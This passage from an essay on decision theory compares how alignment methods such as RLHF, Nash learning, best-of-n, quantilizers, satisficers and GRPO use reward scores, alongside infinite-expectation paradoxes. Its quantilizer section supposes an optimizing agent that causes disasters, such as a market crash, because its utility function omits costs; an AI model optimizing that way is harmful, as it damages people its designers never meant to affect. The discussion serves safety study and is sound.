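Nash learning matches the lower bound on distortion exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in an average comparison. Gölz and colleagues show that this guarantee holds whatever pairs of answers the developer asks about and however close the policy must stay to the original model. They consider the guarantee quite reasonable. If users choose the worst answer over the best one in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34.

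RLHF does worse. With no limit on how far the policy may move, its distortion lies between roughly β (for large β) and the square of the lower bound (about 6.4 at β = 5). With a limit, it can grow exponentially with β. The paper's example has three answers, a, b and c. Most users like c best, find a slightly useful and find b worthless, but a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons are against c, and b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. Ranking b above a would do no harm if the trained model could choose c, but it has to stay close to the original model, which almost never gives c, so training settles on b.

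RLHF has this weakness because one set of scores can't represent several kinds of user at once. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry scores fit people's choices perfectly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developer sampled for comparison.

In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again with Haghtalab among them, attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model gives. They study a version of RLHF that limits the reward to a fixed range. If there is no mismatch, its distortion grows only in proportion to β, as Nash learning's does. Otherwise it also grows with the size of the mismatch. The paper's lay summary describes a model trained without this mismatch as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. That sounds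 more reassuring than the theorem, since a distortion proportional to β can still be large. But the result does address the most alarming criticism of RLHF, and developers can reduce the mismatch by asking people to compare answers from the model they are about to train.

Developers can also use what an AI service knows about its users to adapt its answers to the groups those users belong to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The worst-case bound can't improve if knowing people's groups gives no information about their preferences, but the distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give.

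They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Even at 1.28, the group got 78% of the utility of its best single policy. Real tastes in coffee are evidently far from the worst case, though we may learn little from a choice among four coffees about disagreements over what a chatbot should say. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the work connecting voting rules with training is still in preprint and not yet settled practice.

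### Would a ranking of whole models be enough?

A supporter of the ranking view can fairly reply to Whitfill and Slocum that the information missing from the data is itself a ranking, one of whole models. Their theorem assumes that the developer has preferences over whole models, and the best model is the one ranked highest. In the two-prompt proof, the algorithm fails because nobody asked the developers which of the two models they preferred, and adding that comparison would have settled the matter.

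This is logically right, but such a ranking is hard to collect. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two chatbots such as GPT-4o and Grok 3. The number of possible models also grows quickly with the number of prompts, as the number of combinations did for the foundation choosing among research projects. Twenty prompts with two possible answers each allow more than a million models, although the 20 differences in value between each prompt's two answers would be enough to rank them all if a model's value is the sum of its answers' values.

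People can judge whole models more quickly. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to several models and then bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each, which produced 8,460 valuations. The researchers explained afterwards that they couldn't provide the subscriptions. But someone who judges a model by a few conversations may miss a rare, dangerous medical answer.

A quicker option is to compare improvements on different prompts. We could ask a developer whether they would rather correct the medical error or polish the style of two other answers. This compares two models that differ on three prompts, like those in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment, and takes minutes. We could also ask about a model that corrects the error only some of the time. With the values from their example, 100 for the correction and 0.4 for the polish, the developer would prefer the correction if it happened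 in more than 0.4% of cases. We can calculate from that threshold that the correction is worth 250 times as much as the polish.

So expected value can be treated as a ranking, but a ranking rich enough to guide training already contains the relative sizes. Whitfill and Slocum prove this in general. If preferences over models, including random mixtures of models, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they determine the values of all the answers except for a common unit and a separate zero point for each prompt. As with the comparison-only agent, only how good the answers are in absolute terms remains undetermined.

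*GOPO* (2026) trains on the rank of each reward instead of its size, because the human data were ordinal. This avoids relying on reward sizes that nobody measured. But training on ranks still requires trading some prompts off against others, so the training method sets the weights without any evidence about which prompts matter more.

The ranking view's reply is weaker when users disagree. We can ask one developer which of two models they prefer, but no user can report which model has the higher average utility for everyone. We could let the users vote, which is close to what Nash learning does, but in the example with the 19.9% minority, every vote between two answers is a tie. We have to know how much more the special answer matters to the people who want it before we can conclude that it is better. Defenders of the ranking view can do without that information only if they give up average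 utility as the goal.

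## Ranking options whose expected value is infinite or undefined

Every option so far has had a finite expected value, even if its unit and zero were in doubt. Philosophers also study gambles whose expected value is infinite or undefined. These gambles are a good test of the ranking view, because an agent that can still rank them must be using something other than the size of their expected values.

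### A game worth more than any of its prizes

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and his cousin Daniel, the Bernoulli who wrote about the poor man's lottery ticket, made it famous. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays 2ⁿ, so each possible ending adds exactly 1 to the expected value:

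½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

An agent that maximizes expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play. But three games in four pay no more than $4, and only one in 512 pays over $1,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the first solution to a 1728 letter from the mathematician Cramér. Cramér thought sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If the utility of a prize is its square root, the game is worth the same as a sure $5.83. This solves the problem for the original money prizes, but if we raise them so that their utilities double with each toss, the expected utility is infinite again. Philosophers now usually state the prizes in units of utility.

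Every possible prize is finite, so the player is certain to win less than the game's infinite expected value. The optimizer's curse also leads to disappointment, but it results from errors in the estimates, whereas this player has calculated everything correctly.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, replies that the bank doesn't have to be fully reliable. The expected value stays infinite as long as the chance of payment doesn't fall too quickly as the prizes grow. For example, if the bank pays the nth prize with probability 1/n, the expected value is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite. If the probability is 1/n², the expected value is only about 1.64.

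Any chance of playing the game, however small, also has an infinite expected value. A 1% chance and a 99% chance therefore tie, though the second is obviously better. The same thing happens if we add 1 to every prize. The sweetened game pays 1 more than the original however the coin lands, so it must be better, but comparing expected values can't show this because both are infinite.

### A game with no expected value

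The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. The coin tossing is the same, but the player wins 2 if the first heads comes on toss one, loses 2 if it comes on toss two, wins 8/3 on toss three, loses 4 on toss four, and so on. In general the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, with a minus sign when n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ….

In this order the terms add up to about 0.69. In other orders they add up to something else:

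| Order of the terms | Total |
|---|---|
| As listed | 0.69 |
| Two gains, then one loss, and so on | 1.04 |
| One gain, then four losses, and so on | 0 |
| One gain, then sixteen losses, and so on | −0.69 |

We can get any total we like by changing the order in which we add the terms. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach a total of 5, we add gains until we pass 5, then losses until we fall below it, then gains again, and so on. The terms keep shrinking, so we overshoot by less each time and the total settles at 5. Reordering the terms doesn't change the game, so most writers say the game has no expected value.

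In *Putting Expectations in Order*, Baker (2007) disagrees with this diagnosis. He argues that decision theory gives several conflicting answers here rather than none, and that it is right to be sensitive to the order in which the terms are added. The same probabilities and payoffs could come from a single dart thrown at a line, half of which stands for the first payoff, a quarter for the second, and so on. The dart version has no sequence to follow, which weakens the case for adding the terms in the order of the coin tosses.

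The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every case, so it is clearly better, although neither has an expected value.

### Comparing two games toss by toss

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation gets these easy cases right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, we take the difference between two options in each state of the world, and only then multiply by the probabilities and add:

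relative expectation of f over g = Σ Pr(state) × (utility of f in that state − utility of g in that state).

If the same coin tosses decide both games, the sweetened St Petersburg game pays 1 more than the original in every state. Multiplying that difference by each state's probability and adding the results gives ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + … = 1, so the sweetened game ranks first. The same calculation ranks Altadena above Pasadena. When both options have finite expected values, the sum equals the difference between those values, so the ranking agrees with the ordinary rule.

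Relative expectation is hard to apply when two separate coins decide two St Petersburg games. Each state is then a pair of results, one from each game. The table shows what some of these pairs contribute to the relative expectation of the first game over the second.

| | Second game pays 2 | Second pays 4 | Second pays 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game pays 2 | 0 | −1/4 | −3/8 |
| First pays 4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
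| First pays 8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The entries in the top row approach −½, so the row adds up to minus infinity, as does every other row. Every column adds up to plus infinity. Adding row by row makes the first game look infinitely worse, while adding column by column makes it look infinitely better. Relative expectation therefore can't rank two games that offer the same chances of the same prizes, and it still can't rank them after we add 1 to every prize in one of them.

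Colyvan and Hájek, and separately Christopher Meacham, have suggested a stronger version. It ignores which state produces which prize and compares the two options' results by rank, worst with worst and median with median. On this version, the two independent games are equal, and a sweetened one is better by 1. But it can't compare the Pasadena game with a sure payoff of 0, because the difference between them is the Pasadena game itself.

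Ranking the sweetened game first also means, as Goodsell describes, that you prefer it even though you know you will want to swap it for the other game as soon as you see the result. Suppose it pays 1,025. The other game, still unplayed, has an infinite expected value, so you would now rather have that one. The same would be true whatever your game had paid.

### Comparing the chances of doing well

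Stochastic dominance is another way to justify these rankings. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of payoff, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. The sweetened St Petersburg game has a ½ chance of paying at least 5, while the original has a ¼ chance, and the original is not more likely to reach any level. The dominance holds whether the same coin or separate coins decide the two games.

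This test uses only ordinal information about outcomes, so the comparison-only agent could apply it. It is also very weak. For example, it cannot rank a sure 4 against a coin toss for 9 or 0, because the sure 4 is more likely to yield at least 4 and the toss is more likely to yield at least 9.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that stochastic dominance can rank more options than it appears to for people who care about the total value in the world. They don't know how much value the world contains apart from their choice. Tarsney adds this background value to each option's payoff, assuming it is independent of both the choice and the payoff. With enough uncertainty about the background value, the option with the higher expected value can become stochastically dominant.

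For example, suppose the background amount is as likely to be negative as positive, becomes exponentially less likely with distance from 0, and is 25 away from 0 on average. Then the toss for 9 or 0 dominates the sure 4:

| Chance that the total is at least | −50 | 0 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sure 4 | 0.9423 | 0.574 | 0.0794 |
| With the toss | 0.9426 | 0.576 | 0.0823 |

The toss is slightly better at every level. With this shape of uncertainty, it becomes dominant when the average distance from 0 reaches about 20.

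Gambles on tiny probabilities need far more background uncertainty to dominate a safe option. Pressing Tomasik's red button, which has a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people, dominates saving one person for certain only when the average distance reaches about 1.25 million lives. Tarsney uses this difference to separate ordinary risks, where we must follow the expected value, from extreme ones, where we may decline. This dividing line doesn't protect us much from extreme gambles, because someone whose uncertainty about the world runs to billions of lives would still have to press the red button.

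Dominance needs only an order, but Tarsney's argument also needs numbers, because it adds background amounts to payoffs. He points out that these numbers can come from an order over combinations of background amounts and payoffs, if that order is rich and consistent enough. In the same way, the comparisons between whole language models discussed earlier determined the relative values of the models' answers.

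### Building an order without numbers

Kenny Easwaran has tried both to give the Pasadena game a number and to do without one. In 2008 he proposed using a game's weak expectation, the value that the average payoff is increasingly likely to be close to as we play more independent games. This is about 0.69 for Pasadena and 1.69 for Altadena, so Altadena ranks higher. The proposal relies on the long-run argument. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of a single play. The St Petersburg game has no finite weak expectation, because its average payoff keeps growing.

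In *Decision Theory Without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran aims only to rank options. If you should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, then you should prefer A to C. Suppose A is the sweetened St Petersburg game, B is the original game played with the same coin, and C is the original played with a different coin. A gives a better prize than B in every state, so you should prefer A to B. If we add the principle that options with the same chances of the same prizes are equally good, then B and C are equally good, so you should prefer A to C.

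Adding principles lets the order rank more pairs of options, and Easwaran checks that no later addition reverses an earlier judgement. The order remains incomplete in the version he presents, and he leaves open whether the gaps need more principles or whether some options can't be compared.

He also gives an example in which an agent can rank some options above others, but no assignment of real numbers could represent the whole order. You are entering heaven and can choose a whole number for how happy you will be on each of infinitely many days. One heaven is better than another if it is happier on all but finitely many days. Given any endless list of heavens, we can construct one that is better than all of them by making day n happier than day n in each of the first n heavens on the list. Real numbers can't represent this order because any set of real numbers without a highest member contains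 a list that eventually passes every number in the set.

### The future as a game of this kind

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that real choices may have the same problem as these contrived-looking games. He starts from three claims that many philosophers accept together: a life matters equally whenever it is lived, an outcome is better if it contains more total value, and a risky option is better if its expected value is higher. If the value of the future has no expected value, these claims imply that no option is ever better than any other.

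His model starts at a distant time about which we can predict almost nothing. By then, life may have spread to many places that the expansion of the universe has cut off from one another. No disaster can reach them all, so each cluster of life dies out or founds new clusters independently. If the two are equally likely, life will eventually die out, but the expected number of clusters never changes. Adding up that constant number over endless time gives an infinite expected total of years lived.

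The calculation depends on that balance. If clusters die out at a slightly higher rate than they reproduce, with a difference of d per year, a single cluster leads to an expected 1/d years of life, which is finite. But someone who doesn't know d and thinks all small values are about equally likely still gets an infinite average.

Wilkinson then supposes that these lives are as likely to be bad on average as good. The value of the future could be enormously positive or negative, and the chance that its size exceeds V falls only in proportion to 1/√V, so multiplying V by 100 makes that chance only ten times smaller. The good outcomes contribute plus infinity to the sum and the bad ones minus infinity, as in the Pasadena game. Making good lives somewhat more likely than bad ones doesn't remove either infinity.

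Wilkinson accepts that the model may well be wrong. Expansion may have a limit, or some disaster may be able to destroy every cluster at once. But if the model has any chance of being right, the problem affects the whole prospect. We then can't use expected value theory even to rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when the choice between them makes no difference to the future.

He tests several theories on five kinds of choice. Expected value theory gives no answer to any of them.

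| Choice | Relative expectation, by rank | Weak expectation | Invariant value, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cereals with the same effects | Equal | Silent | Equal |
| Saving a child now, with the future unchanged | Save | Silent | Save |
| Making future lives more likely to be good | Do it | Silent | Do it |
| Reducing the risk of extinction | Silent | Silent | Depends on whether the future leans good or bad |
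| Several of these effects at once | Silent | Silent | Ranks the options |

The last column shows Wilkinson's own proposal, invariant value. To find an option's invariant value, we remove equal amounts of probability from the best and worst ends, calculate the expected value of what remains, and let the amounts removed shrink toward zero. If the good and bad futures are symmetric around 0, they cancel at every step and the result is 0. For the harder choices, he matches the outcomes of two options by rank and applies the same procedure to the differences between them.

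The theory violates the Independence axiom, so mixing two options with the same third option can change how they compare. Wilkinson argues that any theory satisfying Independence here must break some other plausible condition. Cutting equal slivers from both ends may also look arbitrary, since cutting twice as much from one end could give a different answer. He defends equal slivers as the only choice that always gives a symmetrical gamble the value of its midpoint. That principle is reasonable, but it is an addition to expected value theory.

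The biggest drawback is that, if the future leans towards good, this approach ranks any increase in the chance that it happens, however small, above any finite benefit now, including saving any number of present lives. The other extensions that can handle all these choices imply the same.

One could avoid this by giving extreme outcomes less weight, as Cramér did with money, but the reduction has to be strong enough. Taking the square root of each outcome's size, as Wilkinson suggests in a draft of his paper, would still leave both the expected gain and the expected loss infinite for this distribution. Taking cube roots would make both finite. Wilkinson would rather keep the original values if he can, because giving extreme outcomes less weight also changes the ranking of ordinary gambles.

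### Pascal's mugging

Even when every value is finite, a tiny probability of something enormous can determine which option ranks highest. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version of Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an extraordinary benefit in return for your wallet. If you think the promise has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value whenever the promised benefit is worth more than a quadrillion times as much as the wallet.

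Some real choices have a similar structure. Bostrom has estimated that future civilization might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If so, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing that future has an expected value of 10²² lives, over a trillion times the number of people alive today. Tarsney doesn't think it irrational to choose such a tiny chance, but he thinks we should also be allowed to choose a high probability of doing a lot of good instead.

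We could refuse the mugger by giving utility an upper limit. If nothing could be worth more than a billion wallets, no chance below one in a billion would be worth a wallet. The Continuity axiom also supports a limit. If the St Petersburg game is better than a sure 2, and a sure 2 is better than nothing, the axiom requires some gamble between the game and nothing to be worse than the sure 2. But any chance of playing has an infinite expected value, so there is no such gamble. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded.

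Goodsell presents an objection from the philosopher Vann McGee. If utility has a limit, then beyond some number n of happy lives, all further happy lives together add less utility than a chocolate bar adds to the life of a person living alone. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world contains one happy person (heads) or 100n newborn babies (tails). You can either give the lone person a chocolate bar if the coin lands heads, or save 99n babies who would otherwise die if it lands tails. An agent with bounded utility must choose the chocolate. I find this hard to accept, at least if every life is supposed to count equally. Nover and Hájek also object that the theory gives no reason to put the limit in any particular place.

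Another response, which goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. If we ignore anything less likely than one in a million, only the first 19 endings of the St Petersburg game count, and its expected value is 19. But whether a probability is small depends on how finely we describe the outcome. A one-in-10,000 risk of death looks serious, but if it is made up of 1,000 different accidents, each with a one-in-ten-million chance, an agent that checks them one by one will ignore them all. The rule also conflicts with stochastic dominance, because it ranks a safe drink no higher than the same drink with a one-in-ten-million chance of poison.

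Some philosophers try to justify assigning zero probability to very unlikely outcomes by saying that you know a fair coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, and that anything you know has a probability of 1. Goodsell rejects this reasoning.

The remaining option is to accept that huge values can outweigh tiny probabilities, as Tomasik does when he presses the red button. This keeps the ordinary rule and avoids both the chocolate bar and the arbitrary cut-off, but an agent that follows it will give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. The infinite cases also remain. If utility has no limit and the agent assigns any nonzero probability to being offered the St Petersburg game, it can no longer use expected values to distinguish its options and needs one of the extensions.

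Each extension depends on a principle that the standard axioms don't supply. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the St Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games are consistent with those axioms, even values that put Pasadena first. So options can still be ranked when their expected values are infinite or undefined, but even ranking Altadena above Pasadena requires a principle such as dominance. We can't use dominance to decide whether to pay for a game of Pasadena, or whether to give the mugger the wallet.

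## Which AI decision rules need only a ranking

Most AI systems choose among answers or actions with finite scores, so the St Petersburg game isn't a practical problem for them. Whether the sizes of the scores matter depends on the rule that turns them into a choice. One can test this by giving a rule three answers that score 1, 2 and 3, then raising the top score to 30. The order stays the same, so a rule that needs only a ranking will behave the same way both times.

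### Taking the best

An agent that picks the highest-scoring answer chooses the third in both cases, and any other change that keeps the order won't change its choice. But if the scores are expected values, the agent still needed the relative sizes of the outcome values to calculate them.

*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) studies an agent that also needs only a ranking of outcomes. The agent judges each action by a single quantile of its possible outcomes. At the 40th percentile, a coin toss for 9 or 0 counts as 0, so the agent prefers a sure 4. At the 60th percentile, the toss counts as 9, so the agent takes it. Taking square roots of the outcomes changes neither choice. An agent using the lowest quantile picks the action with the best worst case, and one using the highest picks the action with the best best case. The drawback is that an agent using the 40th percentile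 would still take the sure 4 if the toss were for nine million or 0.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If our three answers are equally likely and n is 2, the user gets the third answer, which has the highest score, unless neither draw produces it. Its probability is therefore 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. The second answer has a probability of 3/9 and the first 1/9. These probabilities are the same whether the third answer scores 3 or 30.

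Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average true quality of the chosen answer as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where u is an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that position. The scores themselves don't appear in the formula. As n grows, more of the weight goes to the very top. With n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers nearly half the time, so a reward model can rank most answers well and still give poor results if its order is wrong at the top.

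Best-of-n selection generates n answers and picks the one a reward model scores highest. In one test by Gui and colleagues, reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the models saw both questions and answers, none of the results got clearly worse as n grew. When one model saw only the answers, its results were best at n = 4, and its share of correct choices was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. Rescaling the scores couldn't have prevented this, because it would have left their order unchanged. Gui and colleagues recommend checking a reward model on answers whose true quality is known and limiting n where its highest rankings are unreliable. Best-of-n therefore needs only a ranking once n is set, but choosing n requires some measure of the answers' true quality.

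### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the concern behind them, which is that a utility function may leave out things its designers care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash because its instructions didn't rule that out.

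A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under a behaviour we consider fairly safe, such as imitating people. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With our three equally likely answers, it always picks the third if q is 1/3, and picks the second or third with equal probability if q is 2/3. Raising the top score to 30 doesn't change these probabilities, because the ranking stays the same.

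Taylor's guarantee concerns costs that the utility function leaves out. If no action has a negative cost, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so picking only from them makes each one at most 1/q times as likely as before. No action's contribution to the expected harm can therefore grow by more than that factor. If people take a disastrous action once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will take one at most once in 1,000, even if its utility function ranks every disaster at the top. A maximizer with that utility function could choose a disaster every time.

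So the rule uses only the order of the scores, yet it limits the size of a loss that nobody has specified, because that size comes from the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives the reason for choosing a human base distribution: a teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but shouldn't forget mistakes they often make themselves. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* summarizes Taylor's optimality theorem: if all we know about the true loss is that its expected value under the base policy is bounded, we can't do better than a quantilizer.

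The same commenter suggests best-of-n as a simpler substitute that is almost as good. It has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. An action can be chosen only if it is in the sample, and the chance that n draws include it is at most n times the chance that one draw does.

Choosing q, unlike applying it, requires more than a ranking of actions. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth of actions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top hundredth average 2.67. Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 therefore gains about 0.9 standard deviations of score but allows ten times as much harm. Deciding whether to make that change requires comparing the size of the gain with the size of the harm.

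In *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, Worley doubted that quantilizers, which optimize so little, would do better than picking at random. But if true values and errors are both normal and vary equally, the top tenth of actions by estimate have true values that average 1.24 standard deviations above those of random actions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the more practical objection that limiting an agent's planning everywhere would greatly reduce performance, and considers the method unlikely to be cost-effective.

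The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. Two separate decisions with q = 1/8 can make a pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If the harms from the two decisions add up, the expected total is still at most eight times what it would be under the base distribution. But if the harm comes from the combination, as when two harmless chemicals make a poisonous one, the expected harm can be 64 times as high.

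### Taking the first option that is good enough

A satisficer accepts the first option whose score reaches a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 2.5 and it considers three answers scoring 1, 2 and 3 in that order, it accepts the third, and it would do the same if the third scored 30. But if we multiply all the scores by ten, it accepts the first answer, which now scores 10.

Satisficing is an exception to the claim that uniform optimism changes no choice. With options worth 4, 4.5 and 6.5 and a threshold of 6, a satisficer should accept only the third. If it multiplies every estimate by ten and adds 100, all three exceed the threshold, and it takes whichever comes first.

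A satisficer needs only a ranking that includes the threshold, not how far above it each option lies. If the threshold is "better than doing nothing", the comparison-only agent could apply it by comparing each option with doing nothing. If the threshold is a number, the scores have to be on the same scale as that number.

Worley pointed out that accepting less than the best doesn't prevent disappointment either. Suppose every option is worth 0, the estimates have standard normal errors, and the agent accepts the first estimate above 0.5. The estimates it accepts average 1.14, but it always gets 0.

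### Training with a penalty

The formula behind DPO also shows how reinforcement learning with a penalty uses scores. The best policy weights each answer's probability under the original model (the reference policy) by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If our three answers are equally likely under the reference policy and λ is 1, scores of 1, 2 and 3 give them probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. Raising the top score from 3 to 30 leaves the other two answers with a combined probability of less than one in a trillion.

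Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all the weights for that prompt by the same number, so the policy doesn't change, even if the constant differs between prompts. Multiplying the scores does change the policy, because a tenfold increase in the scores has the same effect as a tenfold decrease in λ. This rule therefore needs scores with a fixed unit, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities don't have. A developer has to choose that unit before a value of λ can specify how strong the penalty is.

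Quantile rewards avoid this dependence on the reward model's scale. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) replace an answer's score with the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Our three answers then get 1/3, 2/3 and 1, whether the top score is 3 or 30. With λ = 0.1, their probabilities become about 0.1%, 3.4% and 96.4%.

The main reason for the change was technical. To train on the score of a single answer, a developer needs to know the total of all the weights, which is the average of e^(score/λ) over the reference model's answers. Rare high scores dominate this average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if scores follow a standard normal distribution and λ is 0.1. Quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when scores are continuous, so the total is exactly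 λ(e^(1/λ) − 1) and doesn't need to be estimated.

They also show that the resulting policy approximates best-of-n with n = 1/λ + 1, which is 11 when λ is 0.1. A rule that depends on the sizes of scores therefore comes close to one that depends only on their order. On programming problems, a model trained this way passed an average of 32.7% of the tests, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimization and 20.9% before training. This result supports the method, but it comes from a single fairly small model and doesn't show that the method works better in general.

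Quantiles lose information about how much an improvement matters. Fixing a medical error and fixing a spelling error earn the same increase in reward if each moves an answer from the middle of the reference model's range to the top.

### Comparing an answer with its group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced for training a mathematics model, gives each answer a score relative to other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage:

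advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

For scores of 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is √(2/3), or 0.82, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. For 1, 2 and 30, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 13.4, so the advantages are −0.74, −0.67 and 1.41. The second answer goes from neutral to discouraged, although its score and rank are unchanged. Both standard deviations are calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of answers, as in Vojnovic and Yun (2025), *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* Dividing by one less than that number gives advantages of −1, 0 and 1 for the first set. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimates depend on this convention.

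A positive affine transformation of the rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that GRPO applies its penalty for leaving the reference policy separately instead of subtracting it from the reward. Multiplying all the rewards by ten therefore doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty. Extreme rewards also have a limited effect. In a group of three, the top advantage can't exceed √2 (about 1.41), however high the top reward is. In a group of two, the better answer always gets 1 and the worse one −1, so Vojnovic and Yun conclude that only the order matters.

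Standardizing removes the absolute level of the scores. Three answers graded 1, 2 and 3 out of 10 get the same advantages as three graded 8, 9 and 10, so GRPO can make a wrong answer more likely because the others in its group were worse. *CoRPO* (2025) warns that this may make training less effective. The comparison-only agent also ignored the absolute level, but it only had to pick the best of the options it was given. In training, making a bad answer more likely can also reduce the probability of good answers that were not in the group.

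Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a single correct answer out of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while four correct answers out of eight get 1 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that GRPO gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This may help with learning from rare successes, but the extra weight doesn't depend on how important the question is.

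*GOPO* replaces the standardized scores with equally spaced ranks, from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. Our three answers get −2, 0 and 2 in both cases. *Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains on ranks, so the algorithm behaves the same if the objective changes but the order doesn't.

Whether ranks are an improvement depends on how far we can trust the gaps between scores. *RRC* (2026) argues that differences in reward should be proportional to differences in real quality, or training will push the model in the wrong direction. Ranks break that rule whenever the real gaps are unequal. For example, scores of 1, 1.01 and 3 become −2, 0 and 2, which makes the two gaps equal. But a reward model's gaps may be wrong too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GRPO for exact rewards, such as whether code passes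 its tests. It recommends ranks for learned scores on subjective tasks, where it reports that GOPO learns faster.

That seems sensible, partly because of ties. If one answer in eight is correct, the seven wrong ones all score 0, and ranking them will give one of them an advantage of 1.43 unless the algorithm treats ties specially. Ranks also don't help if the order is wrong. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, stresses that ranking mistakes within a group mislead GRPO, and they also mislead any method that uses the ranks directly.

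The table compares the rules when the three answers are equally likely under the reference model or base distribution and the satisficer looks at them from left to right.

| Rule | Scores 1, 2, 3 | Scores 1, 2, 30 | Scores 10, 20, 30 | Changes to the scores that are always harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Third | Third | Third | Any that keep the order |
| Best-of-n, n = 2 | 11%, 33%, 56% | 11%, 33%, 56% | 11%, 33%, 56% | Any that keep the order |
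| Quantilizer, q = 2/3 | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0%, 50%, 50% | Any that keep the order |
| Satisficer, threshold 2.5 | Third | Third | First | Any that move no score across the threshold |
| Penalized training, λ = 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% | Almost all on the third | Almost all on the third | Adding a constant |
| Penalized training on quantiles, λ = 0.1 | 0.1%, 3.4%, 96.4% | 0.1%, 3.4%, 96.4% | 0.1%, 3.4%, 96.4% | Any that keep the order |
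| GRPO advantages | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −0.74, −0.67, 1.41 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant |
| GOPO advantages | −2, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2 | Any that keep the order |

### When a safe option is available

Even a maximizer can choose badly when it understands some options better than others. Suppose an agent can take any of three risky actions, each truly worth 0, or a safe action that it knows is worth 0.5. It estimates the values of the risky actions with independent standard normal errors.

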